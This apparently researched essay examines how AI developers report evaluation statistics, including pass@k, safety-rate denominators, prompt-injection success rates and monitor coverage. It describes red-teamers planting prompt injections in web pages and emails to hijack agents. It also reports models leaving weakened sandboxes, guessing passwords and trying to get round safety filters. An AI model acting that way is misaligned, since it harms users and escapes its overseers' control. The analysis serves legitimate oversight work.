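Pass@k also helps to find faulty tests. Anthropic's engineers say that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken. So when a developer reports that its model scored zero on a test of dangerous skills, the zero might come from a flaw in the test.

The main argument against pass@k, which *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) repeats, is that it counts a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. On multiple-choice questions with four options, pure guessing gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Some researchers have tried to fix this by having a second model approve the reasoning before a correct answer counts. But in one experiment in the paper, the scores with and without approval were identical at every step, so the approval filtered out nothing. In the same experiment,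 allowing the model to write longer answers changed pass@64 by over 50 points, so pass@64 does not measure a fixed limit of the model.

Chen and colleagues found that a small version of Codex scored highest on pass@1 with little randomness in its output and highest on pass@100 with much more, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. If a developer tunes the model separately for each k, a table with both measures describes two configurations, and a customer may be able to use only one at a time.

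Milletarì and Kundu also warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after more training, so a model with a low pass@20 could still improve a great deal. Hariri and colleagues found that rankings by pass@k take longer to settle than rankings by average accuracy, which is another reason for caution.

Pass@k is best understood as how often someone will get a correct result if they can try k times and recognise success. It is a good measure of what the model can do for that person. It is a weak measure of how well the model reasons, unless a correct answer is nearly impossible to guess, as with a long program that has to pass many checks.

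### Which measure fits which decision

For a user who can check answers, the right measure is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the user is willing to run. Chen and colleagues showed how much checking helps. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. When the researchers generated 100 programs per problem and kept one that passed the tests, it solved 77.5%. When they kept the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running any tests, it solved only 44.5%. A programmer who has good tests and generates 100 programs can therefore expect a success rate close to pass@100. A patient asking about a drug usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so pass@1 is a better guide, however many times they ask.

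A persistent attacker usually needs only one success, so an overseer should look at the attack success rate for as many attempts as an attacker could make before somebody notices. How many that is depends on the product. An email assistant that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages allows far fewer attempts than one that reads everything. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. So a rate for 200 attempts may overstate the danger to a well-monitored product, though the rate for one attempt understates it if nobody is watching.

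The one-attempt rate matters more when an attacker plants a single malicious web page for many agents to read. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.2% obey, the attacker controls 200 of them. Pass@k would show only that at least one agent was almost certain to obey. The severity of each attack also matters. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and averaging their success rates gives them equal weight.

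For an agent that works unattended, pass^k seems the obvious measure, and Anthropic's guide recommends it where consistency is essential. A sensible k is the number of times the agent will repeat a job before anyone checks the results. If an agent runs the payroll every month and an accountant reviews it once a year, k should be 12. Retries don't help much, because nobody is there to request one. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither its final message nor its list of actions would have revealed the failure.

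Pass^k describes the same task repeated k times, but most agents handle a mix of different tasks. *AgentWorld* treats its pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which would be correct only if all eight wanted the same thing. On Li and colleagues' tasks, Opus 5 has a pass^20 of 47.5%, but its chance of getting 20 requests right in a row would be about 0.03% if each were drawn at random from those tasks. Over 1,000 such requests, it would fail about 335 times, a number that depends only on its pass@1.

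A company deploying an unattended agent therefore needs both measures. Pass@1 shows how many mistakes to expect if the agent handles every request. Pass^k shows roughly what share of the work the company could safely hand over, provided it can tell in advance which requests the agent handles reliably. If it can't, all 335 failures will still occur, even though Opus 5 is consistent on nearly half the tasks.

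## Attempts, scenarios, messages or people: what a safety rate is divided by

Once a product has users, its developer can divide a count of worrying events by people, conversations or messages, as well as by attempts or scenarios, and the resulting rates measure different things. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users and the share of messages that show signs of suicidal planning. In May 2026, Anthropic published rates per attempt and per scenario for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser.

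### "Extremely rare" and a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It calls conversations that raise this kind of concern "extremely rare".

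ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them was 1.2 million people. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* gave that figure, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* put it at over one million.

Both descriptions fit the data. About one user in 670 had such a conversation in a given week, so a user picked at random almost certainly didn't. But in a city with 100,000 typical ChatGPT users, about 150 would have one in a given week, which would matter to the local crisis service. MyJoyOnline reported a similar point from Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology. He said OpenAI's 0.07% rate for signs of psychosis or mania sounds small but can mean quite a few people among hundreds of millions of users. The percentage suited OpenAI and the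 count suited its critics, because bare counts tend to worry readers more than small decimals do.

Neither version shows that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Any group of 800 million people includes many in distress, as OpenAI pointed out. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to that distress, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Other reports made mistakes with the same figures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added up the user rates for psychosis or mania (0.07%), suicidal planning (0.15%) and emotional reliance on ChatGPT (0.15%), and got nearly three million people. But OpenAI says in a footnote that some users belong to more than one group. If the groups overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million. Patient Safety Learning's news summary, *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis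 or suicidal thoughts*, gave 0.07% as the combined rate for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, which is less than half of OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning alone.

OpenAI's post gives six of these rates, three per user and three per message, but no counts of people. A combined total that counted each person once would probably have prevented Gizmodo's mistake.

### Why nobody can convert one rate into the other

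The user rate for suicide includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who only hints at such thoughts could be counted in the message rate but not in the user rate, so the number of people who show any sign of suicidal thinking may be well above 1.2 million.

Even if the definitions matched, a reader would need the total number of messages, which the post doesn't give. Multiplying 0.05% by 800 million users gives 400,000, which is a count of neither people nor messages. Suppose 800 million users sent 20 billion messages in a week, an average of 25 each. Then 0.05% would be 10 million messages, but the total alone wouldn't show whether they came from 1.2 million people who sent about eight each or ten million people who sent one each.

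The right response depends partly on how the messages are spread across users. The Daily Aus describes court documents from a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. He and ChatGPT together mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times in their conversations. A weekly user rate counts a person in that situation once, the same as someone who mentions a suicidal plan in a single message.

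The denominator also affects how large problems look relative to each other. Signs of suicidal planning are about twice as common as signs of psychosis or mania when counted by users (0.15% against 0.07%), while suicidal signs are five times as common when counted by messages (0.05% against 0.01%). Some of this difference could be due to rounding, since 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and some to the broader definition for messages. Emotional reliance is as common as suicidal planning by users but less common than suicidal signs by messages, at 0.03%.

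The user rate also depends on the time period it covers. The yearly figure would be 1.2 million if the same people appeared every week, and about 62 million, or 7.8% of users, if different people appeared each week. A health ministry planning services for a year can't tell from a weekly rate where in that range the actual number falls.

The message rate helps OpenAI's engineers estimate how much traffic will reach the safer models to which it sends some sensitive conversations. However, the rate is so low that small errors in detection could distort it. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had written about suicide, unless OpenAI corrected for such mistakes. Detectors also miss real cases, so the true rates could be higher or lower than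 the published ones.

### How often ChatGPT replied badly

Both rates describe what users wrote, not what ChatGPT answered, so neither measures how safe ChatGPT is. OpenAI's main claim about the answers was that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer that didn't fully meet the company's own guidelines. The reduction was about 65% for suicide and self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance.

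The post doesn't give the share of poor answers in real use before or after the update. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people got one important answer a week. A 65% fall would reduce the weekly number of poor answers from 120,000 to 42,000 if 10% had been poor, or from 12,000 to 4,200 if 1% had been. OpenAI's figures fit both cases, but a regulator might well demand further changes only in the first.

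OpenAI did publish absolute scores from tests, but it chose the test conversations because models were likely to handle them badly. In one test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of poor answers fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that these error rates don't represent average use, and the GPT-5.1 system card repeats the warning. So 9% of 1.2 million, or 108,000, is not a valid estimate of how many people get a poor answer each week.

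Even the size of the improvement depends on which conversations OpenAI counted and who graded them.

| Comparison for suicide and self-harm | Poor answers before | Poor answers after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | Not given | Not given | 65% |
| Hard conversations, automated grading | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Hard conversations graded by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Not given | Not given | 52% |
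| Hard test on self-harm intent, from the addendum | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Hard test on self-harm instructions, from the addendum | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

These five figures don't all measure the same quantity. The addendum counts only answers that break OpenAI's content policies, and the clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the three topics. Automated tests on emotional reliance and on psychosis or mania showed falls of around 90% or more, so OpenAI didn't simply choose its largest numbers for the headline. But someone who reads only "65–80%" won't learn that clinicians found falls of 39% to 52%.

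### One browser test, two columns

For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They planted prompt injections in web pages that an agent would read. The final test had 129 web environments, each of which counts as one scenario, and the attacker had ten tries in each. A program checked whether the agent had obeyed. These are the results for models using extended thinking:

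| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

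The attempt columns show how likely an agent is to obey one of these attacks when it reads it once, and the scenario columns show in how many scenarios an attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries.

Together, the two rates also show how the successes are spread across scenarios. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and about half of their attempts in those scenarios worked. With safeguards, they succeeded in five scenarios, with six or seven successful attempts overall. The safeguards therefore cut successful attempts by about 98% and vulnerable scenarios by about 94%. Both are large improvements, but the number of scenarios an attacker can exploit fell by a factor of 16, compared with 63 for successful attempts.

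The spread matters when an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, an example Anthropic uses in a later system card. If the unprotected agents reading those inboxes followed the attacker's instructions 31.5% of the time, the average attack would succeed against about 315 of them. But if email attacks worked like the browser attacks, more than a third would succeed against few agents or none, and the rest would succeed against about 500 each, which is the number a security team should plan for in a bad case.

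Progress looks smoother per attempt than per scenario. VentureBeat noted that the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded was slightly higher for Opus 4.7 than for Sonnet 4.6, by the equivalent of three scenarios, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 resisted more of the individual attempts, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded in about as many scenarios.

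The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 shows up in both columns, but it may be smaller than it looks. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic used the same attacks on the other models. Attacks developed against Opus 4.8 might have worked on it more often.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. In another test, Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Adding safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The whole rise came from one scenario, where none of the 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them. Anthropic reasonably treats the rise as no real change. With so few scenarios, a single lucky attempt can move the scenario rate by seven percentage points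 but the attempt rate by less than 0.04 points.

### Whether the agent met the attack

In the browser test, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number the model had viewed, because an agent can't obey an instruction it never reads. Dividing by all planted attacks could make a clumsy agent look safe because it got lost before reaching the malicious page. Suppose one agent reads 500 of 1,000 planted attacks and obeys 100, while another reads all 1,000 and obeys 150. The first obeys 10% of the planted attacks but 20% of those it reads, while the second obeys 15% by either measure. The second agent is better at resisting attacks, even though it obeyed more of them. For the Opus 5 system card in July 2026, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack, so the two denominators are the same.

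A rate per attack viewed doesn't measure how often a user's agent will meet an attack. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 web pages a year for its user, and one page in 100,000 contains an attack as good as the red-teamers'. The agent would meet an attack about once in ten years. If 0.5% of attacks succeeded, each user would have about a one in 2,000 chance of a hijacking each year, and a million such users would suffer about 500 hijackings a year. At 31.5%, the chance would be about one in 32, and the total would be about 31,500. If malicious pages were 100 times as common, there would be about 50,000 hijackings a year even with safeguards that kept the rate at 0.5%. The frequency of malicious pages can matter as much as the safeguards, and a test of the model can't measure it.

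Customers also differ in which safeguards they have. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product with browser access, always runs some protection, so the 31.5% describes a setup that no Cowork customer uses. But VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's programming interface comes without the product's safeguards. A company that builds a browser agent on the interface may face a rate closer to 31.5% than to 0.5%, unless it adds its own protection. In July, Anthropic also reported that only one attempt (0.08%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 with its strongest safeguards, called auto mode.

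A product's rate can mix several models too. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that 29 of 1,100 attempted browser attacks (2.64%) succeeded without safeguards against prompt injection. But when a separate safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were against it. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts where Opus 4.8 took over and about 0.9% of those Fable 5.1 handled alone. The combined 2.64% is more useful to someone choosing the product, provided their work triggers the filter about as often, but someone using it to compare models would think Fable 5.1 was about three times as vulnerable as it is.

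### Matching the denominator to the decision

The right denominator is whatever the overseer is deciding about, whether that is one person's risk, the harm to everyone, or an attacker's chances.

To judge one person's risk, an overseer needs to know the rate of harm per exposure (each occasion when the harm could happen) and roughly how many exposures the person will face. For a browser agent, the rate per exposure is the share of viewed attacks that it obeys. For a teenager who already talks to ChatGPT about suicide, it is the share of such conversations that go badly in real use. The 0.15% doesn't help that teenager's parents judge the risk, because their child is already in the group it counts.

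A regulator who cares about total harm needs the number of people harmed in a stated period and the number of users. The number of harmful events is the number of users times the exposures per user times the failure rate per exposure. Converting events into people also requires knowing how often the same person is affected. If any of these numbers is missing, the total is unknown. OpenAI's post lacks the rate of poor answers in real use, and Anthropic's test can't supply the number of malicious pages. A total should also separate serious harm from minor harm. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks in the Fable 5.1 test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, which the 2.64% figure doesn't show.

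The scenario rate is the better measure of an attacker's chance of success, as long as the report states the number of tries. Against Opus 4.8 with safeguards and extended thinking, an attacker with ten tries succeeded in 3.9% of scenarios, almost eight times the rate for single attempts.

The same reasoning applies to a user who keeps pressing a chatbot for instructions on self-harm. OpenAI says that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The 95% could refer to conversations or to answers. If it refers to answers, and each one failed independently, about 36% of conversations with 20 answers would be free of failures. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share would be higher, but an overseer can't estimate it without knowing whether OpenAI counted conversations or answers.

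## Percentages, counts, relative changes and zero results

Even when a report states its denominator, the developer has to choose whether to present successes or failures, a relative or an absolute change, and a count or a share. If nothing went wrong in the test, the developer can report a zero, and readers have to work out how much they can conclude from it.

### Robustness scores and failure rates

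OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a score for how well models resist known prompt injection attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that a model resisted, these are the failure rates:

| Model | Score | Failure rate | Roughly one failure in |
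|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.649 | 35.1% | 3 attacks |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.971 | 2.9% | 34 attacks |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.998 | 0.2% | 500 attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 3.7% | 27 attacks |

Between the last two models, the score fell by 3.5 percentage points and the failure rate rose about 18-fold. Because OpenAI rounded the scores, the true increase in the failure rate could be anywhere from 15-fold to 25-fold.

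OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks it ran, but a failure rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least about 400. In a test of that size, GPT-5.4-thinking would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about 15 times. If the attacks were independent of each other, two equally robust models would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand tests. So the decline in robustness is probably real, but its size would be very uncertain. Because GPT-5.4-thinking would have failed only once, the failure rate could have doubled or risen several hundredfold.

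That uncertainty is the best reason to publish the score. In a test of 400, one more failure by GPT-5.4-thinking would have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have meant dividing by zero. Either change would have moved the score by only a quarter of a percentage point. Higher scores are also better in most of the card's other safety tables, so readers don't have to keep checking whether a high number is good or bad.

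Scores of 0.998 and 0.963 make two models look nearly the same, but out of a thousand of these attacks, about 2 would succeed against GPT-5.4-thinking and 37 against GPT-5.5. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI didn't present the change as a regression, although elsewhere in its GPT-5.5 system card it comments on whether declines are statistically significant. The blogger thezvi did call it a regression in *GPT 5.5*, and thought the earlier 99.8% was too high for a realistic test.

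"18 times worse" can also mislead. GPT-5.5 still failed 89% less often than GPT-5.1-thinking, so a critic and a supporter could each pick the starting model that suits their case. OpenAI printed the full series of four scores, which is harder to misuse.

Converting the score to a failure rate doesn't make it comparable with other companies' results either. OpenAI's 3.7% looks very good beside Anthropic's 31.5% for browser attacks on Opus 4.8, but OpenAI tested only connectors and used attacks it already knew about. The route of an attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks on OpenAI's next model succeeded directly through chat, while more succeeded through tools and outside content.

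### Relative and absolute changes

A sandbox is a closed environment for running an agent. Anthropic weakened one to see whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2's rate is 92% (36 percentage points) lower than Mythos 5's and 6% (0.2 points) lower than Opus 5.5's.

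The second comparison almost certainly means nothing. If Anthropic ran both models once on the same scenarios, there must have been at least 359 of them, because no smaller number gives two counts that round to 3.1% and 3.3%. With 360 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have left the sandbox in 11 and Opus 5.5 in 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 separate scenarios for each model. Using the same scenarios for both would lower that number, but not to a few hundred.

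About 20 scenarios per model would be enough to detect the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5, so that improvement is safe to believe. It covers two updates, since Mythos 5.1 came in between. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) is therefore a fair headline as a comparison with Mythos 5. An overseer choosing between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 should treat them as equal on this test. They may not be equal in real use, because Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, according to the figures cheema quotes.

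The relative figure makes sense here because a weakened sandbox gives a model far more opportunities to leave than a normal one. Both models should therefore leave much less often in ordinary use, where a fall of 36 points would be impossible but a fall of 92% might still hold. However, readers tend to find relative reductions more persuasive. They may take "92% fewer" to mean that the problem has nearly gone, even though Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox in about one scenario in 32.

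Relative changes also depend on whether the developer counts what a model found or what it missed. In a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, rediscovered 81.3%. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, which Pogorelec also gives as a relative increase of 10.2%. With this many vulnerabilities, the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 11 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 missed 18.7%, so Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer. This reduction matters to a software company that wants as few vulnerabilities as possible in its product.

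Other relative changes are reported without a starting level, like OpenAI's 65% fall in poor answers about suicide. In early testing, Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests to Fable 5.2 than to Fable 5.1. That figure may be the most useful one for a customer whose requests were often blocked. Anthropic also says the safeguards are as strong as before. To check that, an overseer would need to know how many harmful requests got through each version's filters, since a filter can block fewer requests by stopping fewer harmless ones or by letting more harmful ones through.

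A relative change can leave it unclear which quantity changed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, and that its responses contain a factual error 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure is possible only if at most 81% of the predecessor's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from any higher share would exceed 100%. The share could have been that low, since OpenAI tested conversations in which users had reported errors. The figure may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, for example from 10% to 7.7%.

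The two figures differ so much because GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each response, which gives it more chances to get one wrong. The improvement per claim helps someone who looks up a single fact, but someone who forwards whole answers to a client gains very little.

### Counts and shares

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

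The number of problems solved is a better measure of the gain to mathematics than the percentage. A proof is just as useful if the model failed on ten other problems, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. The percentage also depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. OpenAI could have raised it above 9% by leaving out the hardest problems, even if the model solved no more of them.

A mathematician with one similar problem has about a one in 11 chance of progress from a single prompt, but a reader who sees only "372 problems" may expect the model to solve whichever problem they bring to it. A 91% failure rate would be a bad exam result, but it doesn't show that the model is weak, because these were research problems and most got only one prompt. More attempts would probably have raised the 9% share, as they do for pass@k. The total also combines full solutions with partial progress,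 so neither 372 nor 9% shows how many problems the model solved.

Developers sometimes report safety incidents as a percentage without giving a count. The Opus 5 system card reports that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions Anthropic monitored. In one case, an early version of the model guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. A percentage is useful for comparing models with different amounts of use, and Anthropic compares this one with Mythos 5's. But it could represent up to 1,000 attempts in ten million completions, or up to 100,000 in a billion. An overseer deciding how many people should review these cases needs the count.

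A large count may also rest on a much smaller number of checked cases. Anthropic said that an earlier Mythos model had found "thousands" of severe software vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim relied on only 198 manual reviews and that it was unclear how many of the flaws attackers could exploit.

A random sample of 198 findings lets reviewers estimate the share that are genuine to within about seven percentage points, whether the full list has 2,000 entries or 20,000. How Anthropic picked the 198 matters much more than how many it picked. If it sent reviewers the most convincing findings first, the share they confirmed would be a poor guide to the rest. A report that extrapolates from a sample should state the sample's size, how the testers chose it and how many cases reviewers confirmed.

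### Tasks left out of the total

A developer can also change a score by leaving tasks out of the denominator. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix problems in real software. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9%, but of 477 tasks. It had left out the other 23 because of problems running them on its own systems. If the missing tasks count as failures, the score is:

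74.9% × 477 ÷ 500 = 71.5%

GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would have been 76.1% if it had solved all 23 omitted tasks, and 71.5% if it had solved none. This 4.6-point range was enough to affect the ranking, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 the same week with a score of 74.5% on all 500. GPT-5 was ahead only if it would have solved at least about two thirds of the omitted tasks.

OpenAI had a sensible reason for using the smaller total. If a task can't run, a failure reflects the company's computers rather than the model. Using the same 477 tasks for all its models also keeps comparisons between them fair. Counting the missing tasks as failures gives a worst case of 71.5%, and it would be unfair to treat that as GPT-5's true score. It is a mistake, though, to compare 74.9% with a rival's 74.5% and declare a winner. Even on identical tasks, a lead of 0.4 points would be far too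 small to show which model is better, since the interval around each score is about four points either way.

Omissions matter more in safety tests, where a few cases can make up most of the failures. Suppose the invented office agent crashed in five of its 100 scenarios, and the company reported misbehaviour in 3 of the remaining 95, a rate of 3.2%. If the agent would also have misbehaved in the five it didn't complete, the rate across all 100 would be 8%. Reporting "3 of 95, with five scenarios not completed" lets an overseer work out both figures.

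### How much a zero is worth

No browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest safeguards, on. The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model may have solved the problem, but explained in the article that the zero applies only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and in 15 when it didn't.

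A zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose attackers can succeed in a share p of all scenarios like these. The chance that one scenario produces no success is 1 − p, and the chance that n separate scenarios all produce none is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

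Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3%. If attackers could succeed in one scenario in 200, Anthropic would still have had a better than even chance of seeing no successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

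The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario, and attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar results. In the tests without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts with extended thinking succeeded, and these successes fell in only 11 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, they would have been spread over about 40. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the upper limit of 0.23% per attempt that it gives for 1,290 attempts is unreliable.

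A standard formula adjusts for this clustering. If testers make m tries in each of n scenarios, the tries are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the results of attempts at the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if they are always the same. The figures from tests without safeguards suggest a ρ of about 0.4. The 1,290 attempts would then give about as much information as 280 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate for a single attempt would be about 1.1%, nearly five times the limit calculated by treating all 1,290 as independent. This is a rough estimate, because ρ might be different with auto mode on.

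The computer-use test, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, is a more extreme example. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If Anthropic had left that scenario out, it would have reported no successes in 2,600 attempts. The rule of three applied to those attempts would have given an upper limit of 0.12%, even though about 7.5% of attempts in the omitted scenario succeeded. Applying the same reasoning to the 13 remaining scenarios instead of the attempts gives a limit of about 21%, which much better reflects how little 13 scenarios can rule out.

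Testing more models on the same scenarios doesn't help either. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had zeros with auto mode, but the three models shared the same 129 scenarios, so their results don't count as 387 separate scenarios. The limit also accounts only for chance. Anthropic selected the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from the web, and an attacker who studied auto mode might find something that the red-teamers didn't.

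Still, "0/129" is a good way to report the result. It is exactly what happened, it describes a setup that customers can use, and it includes the denominator readers need for the rule of three, which "0%" alone omits. But the zeros hide differences between models. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking, and these are the relevant figures for a customer without auto mode.

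Other zeros are harder to interpret because the developer leaves out the denominator. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on coding work from inside the company, a monitoring program rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It rated about 0.01% of the model's turns as severity 3 and none as severity 4. OpenAI doesn't give the number of turns. If at least one turn was rated severity 3, a rate that rounds to 0.01% requires at least about 6,700 turns, so the limit for severity 4 is at most about 0.045%. That is reassuring for a short trial, but it still allows up to about 450 cases in a million turns.

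This calculation assumes that the monitor recognises severe misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3, and it gave the right warning in 97.6% of runs. Those 210 runs again cover only 21 separate cases. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed the description of each category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as severity 3, though it gave 95% of them at least a 2. OpenAI's results could therefore include a new kind of severe misbehaviour under a lower score.

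A search for incidents can miss cases in the same way. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But it would be far too confident to apply the rule of three to all 481 million transcripts and claim a limit of about six in a billion, because nobody knows how many incidents the first scan would miss.

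## Frames, seconds, tokens and tasks as units of effort

A success rate doesn't show how much practice, time or money the successes took. Developers also report these, and the units they choose can make the same system look quick or slow to learn, or cheap or expensive. Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games faced this problem in the 2010s, when they measured effort in frames and hours of play. Developers now mostly count tokens, agents and dollars.

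### Frames, decisions and hours of play

The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, lets a program play dozens of old Atari games by watching the screen and trying to score points. By 2017, researchers usually trained a program on 200 million frames of each game so they could compare it with DQN, an influential earlier system. At 60 frames a second, that is 38.6 days of continuous play.

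Most of these programs chose an action and repeated it for the next few frames, which researchers call frame skipping. With one decision every four frames, 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, or 40 million with one every five frames, another common choice. So a paper that reports 50 million steps may describe the same amount of practice as one that reports 200 million frames.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that researchers reported frame skipping inconsistently. The paper recommends including skipped frames in the total, because how often a program acts is part of its design. Otherwise a program could seem to need less practice just because it made fewer decisions per second.

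Some early studies had measured practice in games played, which is worse because a better player survives longer in many Atari games. Over 1,000 games, a program that lasts one minute per game gets about 17 hours of practice, while one that lasts five minutes gets 83 hours. A program that learns quickly therefore gets more practice from the same number of games, which can widen its lead.

A single total also doesn't show how early the learning happened. Machado and colleagues reported scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. After 10 million frames, or about two days of play, one of their programs had reached 90% of its final score in Freeway but only 48% in Asterix.

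*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test now known as Atari 100k. It gives a program 100,000 decisions, which are 400,000 frames or one hour and 51 minutes of play, one five-hundredth of the usual amount of practice.

Even this paper uses units loosely. It says older methods need "tens or hundreds of millions of time steps", which it equates to several weeks of play. Several weeks is about right for 200 million frames, but each of the paper's own time steps lasts four frames, so 200 million time steps would take five months.

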